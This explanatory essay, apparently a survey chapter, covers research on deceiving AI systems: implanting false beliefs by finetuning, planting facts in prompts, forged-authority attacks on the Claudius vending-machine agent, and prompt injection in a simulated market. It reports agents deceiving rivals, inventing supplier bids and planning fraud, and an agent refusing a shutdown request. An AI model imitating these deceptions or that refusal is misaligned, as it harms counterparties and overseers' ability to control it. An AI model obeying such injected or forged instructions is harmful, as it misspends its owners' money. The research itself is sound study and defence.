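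Models trained on false claims usually kept repeating them when challenged, unless the claims were egregious. In August 2022, voters in Kansas rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. A model trained on documents in which the amendment narrowly passed kept reporting that it had passed 52% to 48%, even after being warned that its training was false and told to reason from first principles. When the researchers attributed its answer to another model with false beliefs and asked what was wrong with the answer, the model raised minor objections about the ban that supposedly followed but did not question the result of the vote.

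Longer reasoning did not consistently weaken a model's belief in the false claims. The researchers tested six of the claims on Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and tried four ways of making it reason for longer. In one case, the model noted that 350°F is common advice for cakes, compared it with 450°F and chose 450°F. Models switched positions partway through their reasoning in at most about 10% of cases. The researchers stopped at 1,200 tokens of reasoning because the model repeated itself after that. They suggest that current training does not reward models for questioning what they firmly believe.

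Reasoning adds no new observations, so it can expose a false belief only if the model still has knowledge that conflicts with that belief, looks for the conflict, and trusts the older knowledge more. A model that accepts 450°F as the correct temperature will tend to explain away recipes that give a different one.

The gravity claim was much less stable. The model used the false law to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. When the researchers showed the model full descriptions of both worlds and asked which was real, it seldom chose the false one. The probability the model assigned to a claim before training accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between claims in how well the training worked, on most measures.

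Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of why. Suppose that 40,000 documents multiplied the odds of any claim by 10,000. A claim that started at 1% would end at 99%, but one that started at one in a billion would reach only one in 100,000. The comparison is imperfect because a language model can retain both laws of gravity and use whichever fits the question, without settling on one probability.

The probe results fit this pattern but are harder to interpret. An ordinary probe classified most of the implanted claims as true. The researchers then implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model and searched for any signal that would separate the two. They identified most of the false claims but missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Detecting a difference doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the false claims, because the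 synthetic documents used more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have picked up traces of that style.

### Why consistency mattered more than credibility

To find out what made the documents effective, Slocum and colleagues began with a poor set that contradicted the invented world in places, referred vaguely to the claim, and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". When they revised the documents to agree with one another and state the claim clearly, the model's belief grew substantially stronger. Making the documents more realistic helped much less. In the finished documents, replacing made-up experts and institutions with famous ones made no difference, and neither did removing names. Rewriting technical language in everyday words weakened belief on some tests, although this changed more than the documents' apparent authority.

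The variety of documents mattered too, but mainly for indirect questions. Paraphrases of a single description were enough to teach a model to answer that cakes bake at 450°F. The claim affected the model's estimate of a bakery's costs only if it appeared in many different kinds of document.

The researchers also labelled every document as a fake that someone had inserted to make models believe something false. Models recognised the warning when asked, yet training on the labelled documents still implanted every kind of claim except the egregious ones. A Bayesian reader who trusted the label would learn nothing from such a document about whether the claim was true, because its author would have written the same thing either way, which makes the likelihood ratio 1.

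The models are probably credulous partly because training rewards them for predicting the next token. If thousands of documents describe the same invented world, learning about that world helps a model predict all of them, whoever their supposed authors are. A model learns less from documents that contradict one another. Training does not require the model to work out how the documents came to exist, so it makes an error like that of the target who heard only about the heads.

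One kind of warning did work. The researchers trained models on conversations that began with an instruction to pretend that the false claims were true. When the researchers removed the instruction, the models no longer believed the claims. The researchers think this training changed how the models play a role but not their ordinary answers.

Models usually came to believe the more plausible claims after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, many more than the 250 used to plant a trigger. The comparison is loose because the two numbers come from different kinds of training. The synthetic documents also made up half of the finetuning data, which only someone in charge of the training could arrange. An outsider who can only post pages on the web would have to compete with everything else written about the subject.

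### False facts in the prompt

Finetuning a separate model for every false fact is slow. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to believe any fact in a specially tagged part of its prompt. They generated about 10,000 false facts and up to 500 documents for each. During training, each document came after a tag containing its fact, so the model learned to continue the text as if the tagged fact were true. They then tested the model on facts it had not seen.

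They counted a response as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. By this measure, on simple questions, their main model, Qwen3-8B (8 billion parameters), believed 9% of new facts before the training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000.

The belief was weaker when users pushed back. In one test, a user told the model that reliable sources contradicted it and, if it persisted, demanded a correction. The original model still asserted the false fact at the end of 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% for the trained model. Models finetuned on a single fact did so more often. A further stage of training, which rewarded the model for using the fact without citing the prompt, raised the trained model's rate from 47% to 55%, but Sutradhar and Roger caution that this may only have taught it to stop mentioning where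 the fact came from.

They therefore looked inside the model with a *Jacobian lens*, a method that translates activity in a model's middle layers into the words it makes more likely. They applied the lens immediately after the model had read a fact and counted how many of the ten most likely words were words such as "false" or "mistaken".

| Model | Fact in the prompt | Average number of "false" words in the top ten |
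|---|---|---:|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Finetuned on one false fact | That fact | 0.006 |
| Finetuned on one false fact | A different false fact | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept tagged facts | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to accept tagged facts | False | 0.013 |

The model trained on tags does not seem to register the false fact as false, but this is weaker evidence of belief than it appears. When the researchers put other false statements in the prompt without the tag, the trained models' count rose to between 0.31 and 0.34. The model may therefore have learned from the tag to stop checking, which is closer to obedience than to learning the fact. This would fit its tendency to give way when a user insists.

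### Belief and role-play

A false answer does not show whether a language model has accepted a falsehood or is playing along with it, because models readily take on roles. An actor who claims to be the King of Denmark, for example, does not believe it and has not been deceived.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a Google DeepMind paper, describes Google's Gemini both holding to a false identity and playing a character. When its prompt stated that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini kept to this identity through most questioning and gave it up only after convincing evidence or unusually forceful prompts. Asking it to "pretend" to be Qwen did not have the same effect. Gemini also played characters in scenarios from MASK, a set of honesty tests. As a Secret Service agent lying to the President about a security breach, it described its own posture and tone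 of voice, as a novelist might. It almost always returned to its usual identity when asked to stop role-playing.

Raising the stakes can also help distinguish a model that believes a false claim from one that is pretending to. Slocum and colleagues asked one model to pretend that a false claim was true and finetuned another to believe it. Both gave the false answer to ordinary questions. When a wrong answer would cause real harm, the pretending model was much more likely to give the true answer, at least for claims about past events and subtle technical falsehoods.

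An implanted belief may pass such tests and still not work like a real one. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) studied *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in its scoring system to get its reward without doing the task properly. Models that learn to do this can start misbehaving in unrelated ways, but presenting the exploits as acceptable during that training prevents the wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny tried to provide this protection in advance, with synthetic documents that described reward hacking as acceptable. The models then described it favourably and approved of their own hacks, but still became broadly misaligned once they had learned to hack in training. Jose and Stastny found that synthetic documents could predictably guide later learning when they added a new association, but had unpredictable effects when they had to override an old one.

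### Can a clever reasoner find the lie?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Smart AIs Spot Lies and Opportunities*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that it is hard to make a smart AI believe falsehoods. Truths are connected, so a reasoner good enough to predict the world will keep running into evidence against a lie. For example, a developer might train a young AI to believe that the Earth is flat, but to protect this belief as the AI improved, the developer would have to hide shadows, tides and trigonometry from it, which would cripple the AI. They claim only that nobody is likely to build a smart AI with such a false belief using anything like today's methods, not that it is impossible in principle.

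Eratosthenes' ancient measurement of the Earth shows how the connections work. When the midday sun was directly overhead at Syene in southern Egypt, it was about 7.2 degrees from overhead at Alexandria, roughly 800 kilometres away. If the sun is very distant, the Earth's curve explains the difference, and since 7.2 degrees is a fiftieth of a circle, the Earth must be about 40,000 kilometres around. A flat Earth would give the same two angles if the sun were only about 6,300 kilometres up. But 8,000 kilometres from Syene, the sun would be 52 degrees from overhead if the Earth were flat and 72 degrees if it were round.

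Someone defending the flat Earth would need another false explanation for that measurement, and that explanation would have its own consequences. Slocum and colleagues faced a small version of this problem with gravity, because they had to decide whether the false law would change the length of a year in their invented world. The more connections a claim has, the harder it is to keep the documents consistent, and the documents worked because they were consistent.

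Suppose two managers meet alone, nobody takes notes, and the first later tells an AI system that the second promised to deliver an order by Friday. If the order would have arrived at the same time either way, almost nothing else in the world depends on whether the second manager made the promise, so the argument from connected truths does not apply. Every other observation has a likelihood ratio close to 1, and unlimited computing power would not recover the conversation, just as it would not recover the unreported tails.

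A capable system can still protect itself by considering what the manager stands to gain and remaining uncertain about his claim, like the judge who ignores cheap talk. But it will then also doubt managers who tell the truth. Many claims fall between the two examples, since meetings often leave evidence in calendars, later emails or the other person's behaviour.

The experiments on implanted facts only partly fit this distinction. False accounts of recent events were easy to implant, unlike false laws of physics. But the researchers grouped claims by plausibility rather than by how many consequences they had. The false claim about baking cakes persisted even though baking temperatures affect recipes, ovens and the chemistry of batter.

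Current models also handle contradictions badly. When the researchers pointed out facts that conflicted with an implanted claim, the models usually kept the claim and found a vague way to reconcile the two. One of the models that Sutradhar and Roger trained had a prompt stating that Bill Gates founded Apple in Seattle in 1995. A user mentioned that Apple's own history places its founding in Cupertino in 1976. The model had enough related knowledge to reveal the conflict, but it used that knowledge to defend the false claim. It replied that Apple had rebranded its Cupertino office as its headquarters in 2006, which had confused people.

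Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that these models are still immature, and that their argument concerns systems that pursue an anomaly until they have explained it. They point to the small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit that helped Einstein show that Newton's theory was wrong. But an anomaly can go unexplained for a long time, because it shows that some belief is false but not which one. Astronomers knew of the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit for more than half a century, and some of them blamed an undiscovered planet.

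New evidence changes a model's beliefs more effectively than argument does, whether or not the evidence is true. When Slocum and colleagues had a simulated web search return a detailed true account to a model with an implanted false belief, the belief weakened substantially. But the false account was similarly persuasive when the search returned it to a model that had never been finetuned. Access to outside information therefore protects a model only as far as the model can judge what it reads, and prompt injection also exploits the limits of that judgment.

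### Do larger and newer models resist better?

Slocum and colleagues found no sign that false beliefs are harder to implant in larger models, though more capable reasoners might be expected to resist deception better. They used synthetic document finetuning to implant six false claims in models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, and the larger models believed the claims at least as strongly as the smaller ones. In OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, the method worked best on the largest model. The researchers suspect that larger models generalise better from a small amount of training. Teaching a model how the method works did not protect it.

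Evidence about prompts points the other way. Sutradhar and Roger also trained Qwen3.6-27B, a newer model with 27 billion parameters. It acted on about 90% of the false facts in its prompt, but it usually cited the prompt when it did. It acted on them without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. The two models belong to different generations, so size may not explain the difference. Sutradhar and Roger say that more capable models could be harder to convince because they have stronger prior beliefs and are better at noticing conflicts, but leave the question to future work.

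In Google DeepMind's tests, larger and newer models were also generally less likely to find the MASK scenarios plausible. When asked who would write such a prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI safety researcher. But those questions encouraged suspicion, and a model might not have considered the matter without being asked.

These findings are compatible because a false prompt leaves the model's earlier knowledge intact, while finetuning changes it. Greater ability can help a model notice that a prompt conflicts with what it knows, but it can also help the model absorb a falsehood during finetuning. None of these experiments included the strongest models of 2026. The comparisons between sizes also did not let the models gather their own evidence, which is where Yudkowsky and Soares would expect a more capable system to have the greatest advantage.

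## AI agents in shops and markets

Language models increasingly work as agents that order stock, set prices and pay for things, relying on what customers and suppliers tell them. A false statement in a prompt can then cost money, and if the agent cannot check the statement, deceiving it takes no special skill.

### A vending machine in a newsroom

In November 2025, Anthropic offered the Wall Street Journal a vending machine run by one of its Claude models. Joanna Stern, the reporter who looked after the machine, described what happened in an article that To Vima republished. The agent, Claudius, had instructions to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers. It took staff requests through the chat application Slack, compared products online, decided what to stock and set the prices. A Hebrew version of the article, Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים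 במשרד*, adds that Claudius started with $1,000. At first a person had to approve its orders, and later it could make single purchases of up to $80 by itself.

The machine was a cabinet with a fridge and a touchscreen. It had no sensors or locks, so Claudius could track the stock only from what Stern entered and what customers paid for.

Claudius followed its rules while only a few people were in the Slack channel, but then nearly 70 journalists joined. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. Rob Barry, the paper's director of data journalism, made up a company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat. He told Claudius that it was breaking this rule and had to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. Around the same time, it agreed to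 buy a PlayStation 5 (for "marketing purposes"), a live fish and some bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it had lost more than $1,000.

After a week, Anthropic replaced the underlying model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with Sonnet 4.5. It also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive to supervise Claudius. Seymour Cash ended the giveaway, and for a while Claudius refused discounts and unusual requests.

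Long then showed Claudius a PDF as evidence that the business was a Delaware public-benefit corporation whose mission included fun for the newspaper's staff. She also supplied notes from a board meeting that never took place, at which the board had supposedly suspended Seymour Cash's power to approve decisions and stopped all for-profit sales. Claudius told Seymour Cash about this. After the two agents discussed it, Seymour Cash accepted the board's decision, and everything was free again.

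### What the journalists knew

The journalists had an advantage over Claudius because they knew a few facts about their own workplace: the rule didn't exist, the board had never met and Long had produced the papers herself. Claudius would not have known these facts even with expert knowledge of company law.

Claudius could have checked some of the claims. Delaware has a public register of companies, and Claudius could search the web. It could also have asked Andon Labs, the startup that had built the shop for Anthropic, whether there was a board. Barry's rule was harder to check, because a newspaper's internal rules are not usually public and the people Claudius could ask in the channel wanted free snacks.

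Even without checking or spotting a flaw in the papers, Claudius could have found reason to be suspicious by asking how likely somebody was to forge them. Suppose it initially gave such a board decision a 1% chance of being real, and expected a real decision to produce papers like these 90% of the time. If it put the chance of a forgery at 0.1%, seeing the papers would raise its belief to 90%. If it put that chance at 50%, because dozens of journalists were trying to outwit it, its belief would rise only to 1.8%.

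It is unclear how much Claudius reasoned about the papers, if at all. In *Project Vend* (2025), an account of its own shopkeeping experiments, Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training models to be helpful. The agents made business decisions much as a friend who wants to be nice would. If so, the journalists exploited Claudius's inclination to agree as well as its false belief.

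Anthropic and Andon Labs also suggested that the long conversations had filled the model's *context window*, the amount of text it can consider at once, and that Claudius had lost track of its goals. Anthropic had already run into this limit in its first office shop, where the agent needed a tool for keeping notes because the shop's full history would not fit. The model in the newsroom also had fewer safeguards than the version that Anthropic sells. We can't tell from the newsroom test how much each of these factors mattered, because nobody varied them one at a time.

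### Procedures that helped and a manager that didn't

Anthropic had been running a similar shop in its San Francisco office since earlier in 2025. In the first phase, employees talked Claudius into selling them tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and changed how the shop worked, and the shop then rarely lost money over a week.

Making Claudius follow procedures was one of the most useful changes. Before answering a request for a new product, it had to check the price and delivery time with its research tools. It then tended to quote higher prices and longer waits, but these were more realistic. The inventory system now always showed what Claudius had paid for each item. Claudius could also send customers a payment link and collect their money before ordering, although it still had to go through a person to buy anything.

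These changes made Claudius less dependent on what customers told it. A customer can claim that a cube is worth very little, but cannot alter the purchase price in the inventory system. When customers pay in advance, Claudius no longer has to judge whether they will keep a promise to pay.

Supervision by Seymour Cash, the shop's chief executive, worked less well. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but Seymour Cash approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop revenue. Anthropic concluded that the shop may have started making money despite this supervision.

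Seymour Cash used the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots. If two independent reviewers each miss 10% of false claims, only 1% get past both, but a second reviewer who misses the same claims as the first adds nothing. Seymour Cash was at a further disadvantage in the newsroom because it learned about the board's decision from Claudius.

Claims about authority still caused problems in Anthropic's office. During a vote to name the chief executive, one employee claimed that their entire part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", a name suggested by a colleague called Mihir. Claudius accepted this without evidence. After someone proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir was now chief executive, and the people running the project had to step in. Anthropic had added no new defences against manipulation, so these results show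 only what better models, tools and instructions achieved.

Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Claudius could not have found out online how Mihir's colleagues had voted, but it could have found this law, so a procedure for checking contracts might have prevented the mistake.

### Later agents, as targets and as deceivers

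*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a more encouraging test from the same year, in which about 25 journalists at Fortune tried to break Vendo, an Andon Labs agent whose job was to buy supplies for a conference. Vendo refused to buy firearms, marijuana or edible insects. One editor used Claude to write a letter on a hotel's letterhead that named senior Fortune staff and told Vendo to treat a request as official, but Vendo rejected this too.

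The letter resembles the forged board papers, so the refusal may be a sign of progress. But the test was informal, and Vendo may have refused because of the request itself, without doubting the letter. Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, said he was relieved that illegal goods were not so easy to get, which suggests that an agent should refuse the request no matter who signs the letter. A harder test would use forged authority for an ordinary purchase and include some genuine letters to see whether the agent accepted them.

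Vendo also refused when a journalist asked it to shut itself down and return control to a human. Refusing is reasonable if the request comes from a prankster, but would be dangerous if it came from the owner. Even when no one was trying to deceive it, Vendo recorded some items as bought when they were not, because it was handling dozens of requests at once.

Andon Labs tests more models in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending business for a long period and some suppliers are dishonest. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 struggled because it trusted its suppliers too much. It paid one supplier before receiving the order details, and that supplier turned out to be out of business. Claude Opus 4.6 did much better, turning $500 into just over $8,000 on average across five runs.

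In a version of the simulation with competing agents, Opus 4.6 directed its rivals to expensive suppliers and later denied it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 later set a record average balance of $11,182 in competitive runs, and that it invented supplier bids and broke agreements with other agents. These results suggest that an agent that is harder to cheat may also be better at cheating others, though agents might behave differently in a real business than in a simulation.

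### Fake awards and false instructions

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied deception in a simulated market where agents represented both customers and businesses. A customer's agent might look for the lowest price on a certain dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating. It searched the listings, questioned the businesses' agents, received their offers and paid for one. The researchers also ran markets for building contractors, and they invented all the customers and businesses.

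They then let businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Some claimed awards they had not won, or made up reviews and customer numbers. Others warned of food poisoning at nearby restaurants. The rest used *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants text written so that an AI agent reading it will take it for an instruction. The basic version made the description appear to end, then added a fake system instruction telling customers' agents to always choose that restaurant. The stronger version imitated an emergency alert, claiming that inspectors had closed a named rival because of an E. coli outbreak and that the FBI was investigating the others.

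Prompt injection is possible because a model reads its owner's instructions and outside material in the same stream of text. Labels can show who supplied each part, but the model has only learned to respect them, and nothing forces it to. Unlike an ordinary false fact in a prompt, the attack misrepresents who is entitled to give orders, as the forged board papers did.

The models responded very differently. Bansal and colleagues measured the average number of payments, out of three, that went to the manipulating business. With GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average was typically below one, and Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected by any of the tactics. Gemini was more vulnerable to the emergency alert, with an average of 1.6 payments in the restaurant market. With GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, prompt injection often diverted every payment. The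 two small models also paid more to businesses with fake awards or reviews.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures do not measure how often prompt injection succeeds against 2026 models. The attacks were also fixed texts that did not adapt to their target, unlike the attacks that kept beating KataGo.

Even a low success rate can be dangerous when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts works is 63%. A single success may be enough if it causes an irreversible payment.

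A model can resist false claims by ignoring every claim it cannot check, as the judge did with cheap talk. That works well in this market, where the awards were fake, but it would penalise a restaurant that had really won an award.

Businesses could also gain an advantage without lying. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time. Sonnet 4.5, the model least affected by manipulation, always took the first offer in some conditions. A restaurant could therefore win its order by replying quickly, even if a later offer was better.

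### Stronger and weaker negotiators

In December 2025, Anthropic ran a market in which AI agents traded with one another on behalf of its employees. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (April 2026) describes how Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings and haggled on Slack without consulting anyone. In the main run, they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees later exchanged the goods.

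Anthropic ran the same market four times in parallel, but only one run counted. In that run and one other, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the remaining two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead.

In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals on average. Anthropic also compared 161 items that sold in at least two of the four runs. An Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large relative to the median price of $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did, with the same buyer and seller both times.

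This was unequal bargaining, and the results don't show that it was deception. In one example, Haiku asked $40 for a laboratory-grown ruby, and the buyer bargained it down to $35. Opus asked $60, attracted several bidders and got $65. Haiku could have lost money by asking too little and conceding too much, even if Opus never told it anything false.

Some agents said false things. One told another it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic thinks the model had slipped into playing a human. The two agents were arranging a free day out with someone's dog, so the story had no obvious bearing on a price.

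The people with weaker agents did not seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave an average of 4.05 to deals by Opus and 4.06 to deals by Haiku. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. They ranked the results without knowing which model had produced them, and 17 preferred their Opus run while 11 preferred their Haiku run. If people had no preference, a split at least that uneven would happen about a third of the time.

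The participants were volunteers trading with their colleagues, and Anthropic did not make the market especially competitive. Their satisfaction may not carry over to a market of strangers. But the result shows that asking people whether a deal was fair is a poor way to tell whether a better agent would have got them a better deal.

### Markets in which one side knows more

Project Deal varied the agents' ability, while other experiments vary what the agents know. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) includes a negotiation in which one agent has private knowledge of the other's constraints and can use it to choose opening offers that leave the other with as little as possible.

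A seller can gain a lot by knowing the most a buyer will pay. Suppose an item costs the seller $60, and the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anything from $60 to $100. A seller who doesn't know the limit and can name only one price does best by asking $80. The buyer accepts half the time, and on average the seller gains $10 and the buyer gains $5. A seller who knows the limit asks for exactly that amount, which raises the seller's average gain to $20 and cuts the buyer's to zero. The seller exploits a secret but doesn't deceive the buyer, who has no false belief about the item or the price. The buyer's best defence is to keep the limit secret.

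Huang and colleagues describe another risk that does involve deception. An agent with privileged information in a cooperative task may omit, distort or invent details to improve its own payoff, and the agents that rely on its report then act on false or incomplete information. Across their experiments on self-serving behaviour, warnings and instructions to behave fairly were often not enough when agents gained from behaving badly and nothing in the environment prevented it.

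Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, studied markets where only the seller knows what the buyer needs. Car repairs and medical treatment are common examples. In their simulations, four sellers and four buyers all used GPT-5.1. Each buyer was equally likely to have a small or a large problem, and only the sellers knew which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and solved only small problems, while an expensive one cost 6 and solved both. A buyer gained 10 if the treatment worked, minus the price, and could earn 1.6 by staying out of the market.

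The sellers first set a price for each treatment. The table shows what happened in one-round markets where the sellers had no instructions about what to aim for.

| Rule | Average prices, cheap and expensive treatment | Buyers who took part | Sellers' intentions |
|---|---:|---|---|
| No rule | 5 and 8 | None | Give the cheap treatment and charge the higher price |
| Buyer can see which treatment it received | 4 and 7 | All | Widespread cheating over the treatment |
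| Seller must solve the problem | 8 and 8 | All | Overcharge when possible |

With no rule, the buyers avoided fraud by staying away, but nobody got a treatment. The second rule stopped sellers from charging for a treatment they had not given. However, sellers still had a reason to give everyone the cheap treatment, because it earned them a profit of 2 and the expensive one earned only 1. A buyer who always gets the cheap treatment pays 4 every time and gains 10 half the time. That averages to a gain of 1, less than the buyer would earn by staying out. The buyers took part anyway. Erlei and Meub conclude that the buyers looked at how low the prices were and not at what the prices encouraged sellers to do.

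The third rule guaranteed that every treatment worked. At a price of 8, buyers gained 2 each, slightly more than they would have earned by staying out. Sellers could still overcharge, but overcharging only changed how buyers and sellers divided the gains.

Erlei and Meub also ran 16-round markets without the third rule. Prices fell, and nearly all buyers were taking part by the fourth round. Sellers told to maximise their own payoff still planned to give almost everyone the cheap treatment.

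Letting buyers recognise sellers from earlier rounds did not reliably help the buyers. When sellers were self-interested and faced no other restrictions, the four buyers together earned an average of $55 over the whole game with recognition and $160 without it. They would have earned $102 by staying out. The effect was reversed when sellers had no stated aim, with buyers earning $184 with recognition and $103 without it. The buyers did not use what they knew about individual sellers to force them to be honest in either case.

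Instructing sellers to care only about fairness, or about the total payoff of both sides, removed most of the fraud. This is compatible with what Huang and colleagues found about warnings, because a warning leaves the agent's original aim in place, whereas Erlei and Meub replaced it. In a real market, however, buyers cannot see what instructions a seller's agent has.

### What better models can and cannot fix

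Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to fake awards and prompt injection in Magentic Marketplace, but a few weeks later the same model, running as Claudius, accepted Long's forged board papers. The simulated restaurants used fixed texts, while Long could adapt her story to an agent she had already manipulated once. A customer's agent could also ignore the restaurants' boasts and compare menus and prices, but Claudius had to decide whose orders to follow.

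Better models and procedures can correct mistakes when the agent has the relevant information or can look it up. Claudius stopped selling so much at a loss once it could see what its stock had cost, and a buyer in Erlei and Meub's market could work out from the prices that sellers had a reason to cheat. A better model can also give less weight to a claim that benefits the speaker. But forged minutes can have exactly the same wording as genuine ones, and then no analysis of the text can tell them apart, so the agent needs evidence from a source the forger does not control.

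*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security for agents that make payments, describes systems that could provide some of this evidence. Some authenticate payments or confirm an agent's identity. Others hold a payment in *escrow*, meaning that a third party keeps the money until someone has judged whether the seller delivered what it promised. Some of these systems were already in use in early 2026, but many were still drafts or proposals.

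A spending limit reduces how much money an agent can lose by being wrong. An agent that can spend only $80 at a time may still believe a false story, but it cannot empty its account in one purchase. The limit has to be outside the agent's control, or a persuasive customer could talk the agent into raising it.

Authentication proves who sent a message or authorised a payment, but not whether the reason for it was true. An agent that believes a false alert about a rival restaurant will make a properly authorised payment to the wrong business. Escrow requires a judge who can assess the goods, and Mao and colleagues warn that an AI agent in this role becomes a new target for attack. The rule that sellers must solve the buyer's problem worked in Erlei and Meub's simulation because the program enforced it, but they note that proving an expert cheated is often impossible in real markets.

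## Developers who control what a model sees

The journalists who fooled Claudius controlled only their own documents, so it could have checked their story elsewhere. A language model deceived by its own developer may have no independent source to check. The developer chooses its training data, can edit the text it reads, and runs the software that carries out its searches. Developers also invent situations to test how a model behaves. These powers could let people mislead a system more capable than they are, but they also make it hard for people to convince such a system when they are telling the truth.

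### A deceiver with unlimited attempts

A developer can show a model an invented story, note what made it suspicious, and try a better story on a fresh copy that has no memory of the first. People who try to fool one another usually get only one attempt, and the target remembers it. If only one version of a story in a thousand works, the developer can run all thousand and keep that one. A model can therefore be deceived even if it is better at spotting lies than its developer is at telling them. Similarly, the Go program KataGo lost to a weaker program that had practised against a fixed copy of it.

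Letting the model investigate doesn't necessarily protect it from deception. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden points out that a dedicated deceiver could pause a model every time it searched the web and write false results to match the search. This takes more work than preparing a false document in advance, but the model would not notice the pause. The developer can also change the model's beliefs directly through synthetic document finetuning. Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that smart AIs spot lies is weaker here because it depends on the AI encountering evidence that the deceiver did not arrange.

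A developer cannot falsify everything, since a general-purpose model needs a decent understanding of the world to be useful. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) acknowledges this limit but still describes AI models as unusually vulnerable. It adds that no law protects them from fraud.

### Why a real offer is hard to believe

Developers have good reasons to test models in staged situations. They need to know whether a model would help someone build a weapon, and they cannot safely find out by letting it do so. But if researchers suspect that a model has goals of its own and sincerely offer it money or computing time for evidence of them, the model has reason to think that the offer is another test and will not be honored. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, Alexa Pan of Redwood Research says that developers have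 an especially strong incentive to trick AIs into revealing such goals, which would make the AIs wary of deals.

Suppose 90% of the offers a model sees are staged, and the two kinds look alike. If L is the probability of seeing these particular words in either kind of offer, Bayes' rule gives

P(real | offer) = 0.1 × L / (0.1 × L + 0.9 × L) = 0.1

The model is equally likely to see this text whether the offer is real or fake, so reading the offer more carefully doesn't help. A more intelligent model might notice differences that others miss, but if there are none, it should also assign a probability of 0.1 to a real offer being real.

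Now suppose every real offer carries some signal, which also appears in a fraction s of the staged ones. The probability that an offer with the signal is real is

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9s)

| Staged offers that carry the signal | Probability that an offer with the signal is real |
|---:|---:|
| 100% | 10% |
| 10% | 53% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 99% |

The signal can be anything, including a phrase, as long as developers rarely use it when they are lying. The more tests they run, the rarer that use must be. Tests are easy to repeat, so there might be 9,999 staged offers for every real one. A signal that appeared in only 0.1% of the staged offers would then raise the model's belief that an offer is real to only 9%.

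The model must also believe that the signal is rare in staged offers. Suppose the developer has told it that 1% of staged offers carry the signal, but the model thinks there is a 30% chance that this is a lie and that all of them do. The model then estimates a 30.7% chance that a staged offer carries the signal, and its confidence that an offer with the signal is real falls from 92% to 27%.

### Finnveden's case for honesty

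Finnveden wants developers to adopt a policy on lying to AIs that AIs can understand, that lets them trust people when trust matters most, and that still allows the lies needed to prevent catastrophes. He thinks developers would do relatively little harm to trust by giving a model false information about weapons, misleading it about the security measures around it, or staging opportunities for it to misbehave. Developers could even tell the model that some of what it has read on these subjects is false, without saying which parts. This would leave the model uncertain, but he would no longer call it deception.

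He is more concerned about experiments that place models in strange situations to study how they behave. A model that expects endless invented situations may doubt every situation it meets. But he considers these experiments too valuable to give up, so he proposes ways to limit the damage.

One proposal is never to deceive AIs about deals. Developers would list the situations in which honest negotiation could matter, such as paying an AI to reveal its goals or to show its full abilities, and avoid staging anything too similar. He admits that "too similar" is vague. Another proposal is to choose an "honesty string", a sequence of characters that developers would use only when telling the truth, though they could still lie without it.

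He also proposes compensating AIs that are harmed by helping people, especially if someone deceived them. Suppose a model would lose 20 units of whatever it values by revealing its goals, and is offered a payment worth 100 units for doing so. If it thinks the offer has a 10% chance of being real, the payment is worth only 10 units to it on average, so it refuses. But suppose it also thinks there is a 60% chance that the developer will make up its loss if the offer is false. It then expects 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.6 × 20 = 20.8 units, slightly more than the 20 it would lose, so it accepts.

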